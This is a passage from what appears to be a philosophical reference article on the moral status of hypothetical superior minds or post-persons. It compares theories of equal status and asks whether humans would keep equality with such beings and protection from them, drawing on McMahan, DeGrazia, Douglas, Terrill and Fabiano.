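| One threshold, at personhood | The same as ours | Yes | Only when it would be right to do so for another human |
| A second threshold above humans | Higher | Yes | Yes, and perhaps more easily than for another human |
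| Equal consideration of interests | The same as ours, and as any sentient animal's | Yes, in that similar interests count equally | Yes, if it has enough to gain, unless rights forbid it |
| Rawls's two moral powers | The same as ours if it has both powers | Yes | Not because of its greater abilities |
| Incomparable worth | Neither higher than ours nor equal to it | No, but nobody ranks higher | Not on the grounds that it is worth more |
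| Equality as a commitment | Depends on whom the commitment covers | Yes, while people keep the commitment | Not by those whose commitment rules it out |

Equality among humans is at risk mainly if worth rises steadily with capacity, and on that view humans were never equal. Kagan's practical realism is an exception. It gives ordinary adults the same status partly because people cannot reliably apply a rule with many levels, but superior minds might find such a rule easy to apply. If the best moral rules for those minds divided humans into several levels, their arrival could disturb our equality with one another as well as with them. Kagan could reply that humans should still follow the rules that work best for humans, but then a human's status would depend on who was dealing with her.

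Treating equality as a commitment creates another difficulty. Phillips and Sagar explain why people should regard one another as equals, but a superior mind might never have made this commitment and might not share the values behind it. Humans could still condemn it for treating them as inferior, but they would have trouble giving it a reason to stop, which matters more when the other party has most of the power.

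### Equality with superior minds and protection from them

Humans could have a lower status than superior minds and still keep nearly all their protection. In McMahan's example, killing a human is justified only if it saves at least 1,000 other humans or 900 supra-persons. If nobody may experiment on us because we are accountable for reasons, then post-persons may not either, however much higher their status is.

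A higher status might affect who receives help without affecting whom others may harm. Suppose an ordinary human and a post-person both need a hospital's only ventilator. If the post-person has a higher status, perhaps the doctor should treat her first. But it does not follow that the doctor may take a kidney from a healthy human to save the post-person.

Humans could also lose protection while keeping equal status. In a comment on DeGrazia's argument, Douglas points out that enhanced beings would probably have more and stronger interests than us. Even if similar interests counted equally, a health service might be right to deny us basic treatment to pay for sophisticated treatment for them. A super-beneficiary would have the same advantage on a much larger scale. DeGrazia counts it in favour of the Interests Model that no being could have a higher status than ours, but this would not protect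 a patient from being refused treatment. Douglas adds that our wish not to rank below other beings is not evidence of what status they would have.

Terrill suggests that the prospect of superior minds gives us a reason to strengthen protections for beings with lower status now. If higher beings may use lower ones whenever the benefits are large enough, post-persons could one day be permitted to use us. A stricter rule, such as one against killing any self-aware being for the benefit of others, would protect some animals now and humans later. This appeal to self-interest does not show that the stricter rule is correct. But people who think it would be wrong for post-persons to use humans in medical experiments should ask whether their reasons also apply to the animals that humans use.

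Moral protection does not guarantee safety, because a powerful being can ignore the rights of others. Fabiano cites our treatment of animals as evidence that beings with higher status can still wrongfully harm those below them. A superior mind might sincerely accept humans as its equals and still harm them through error or indifference, while one that ranked itself far above us might leave us alone.
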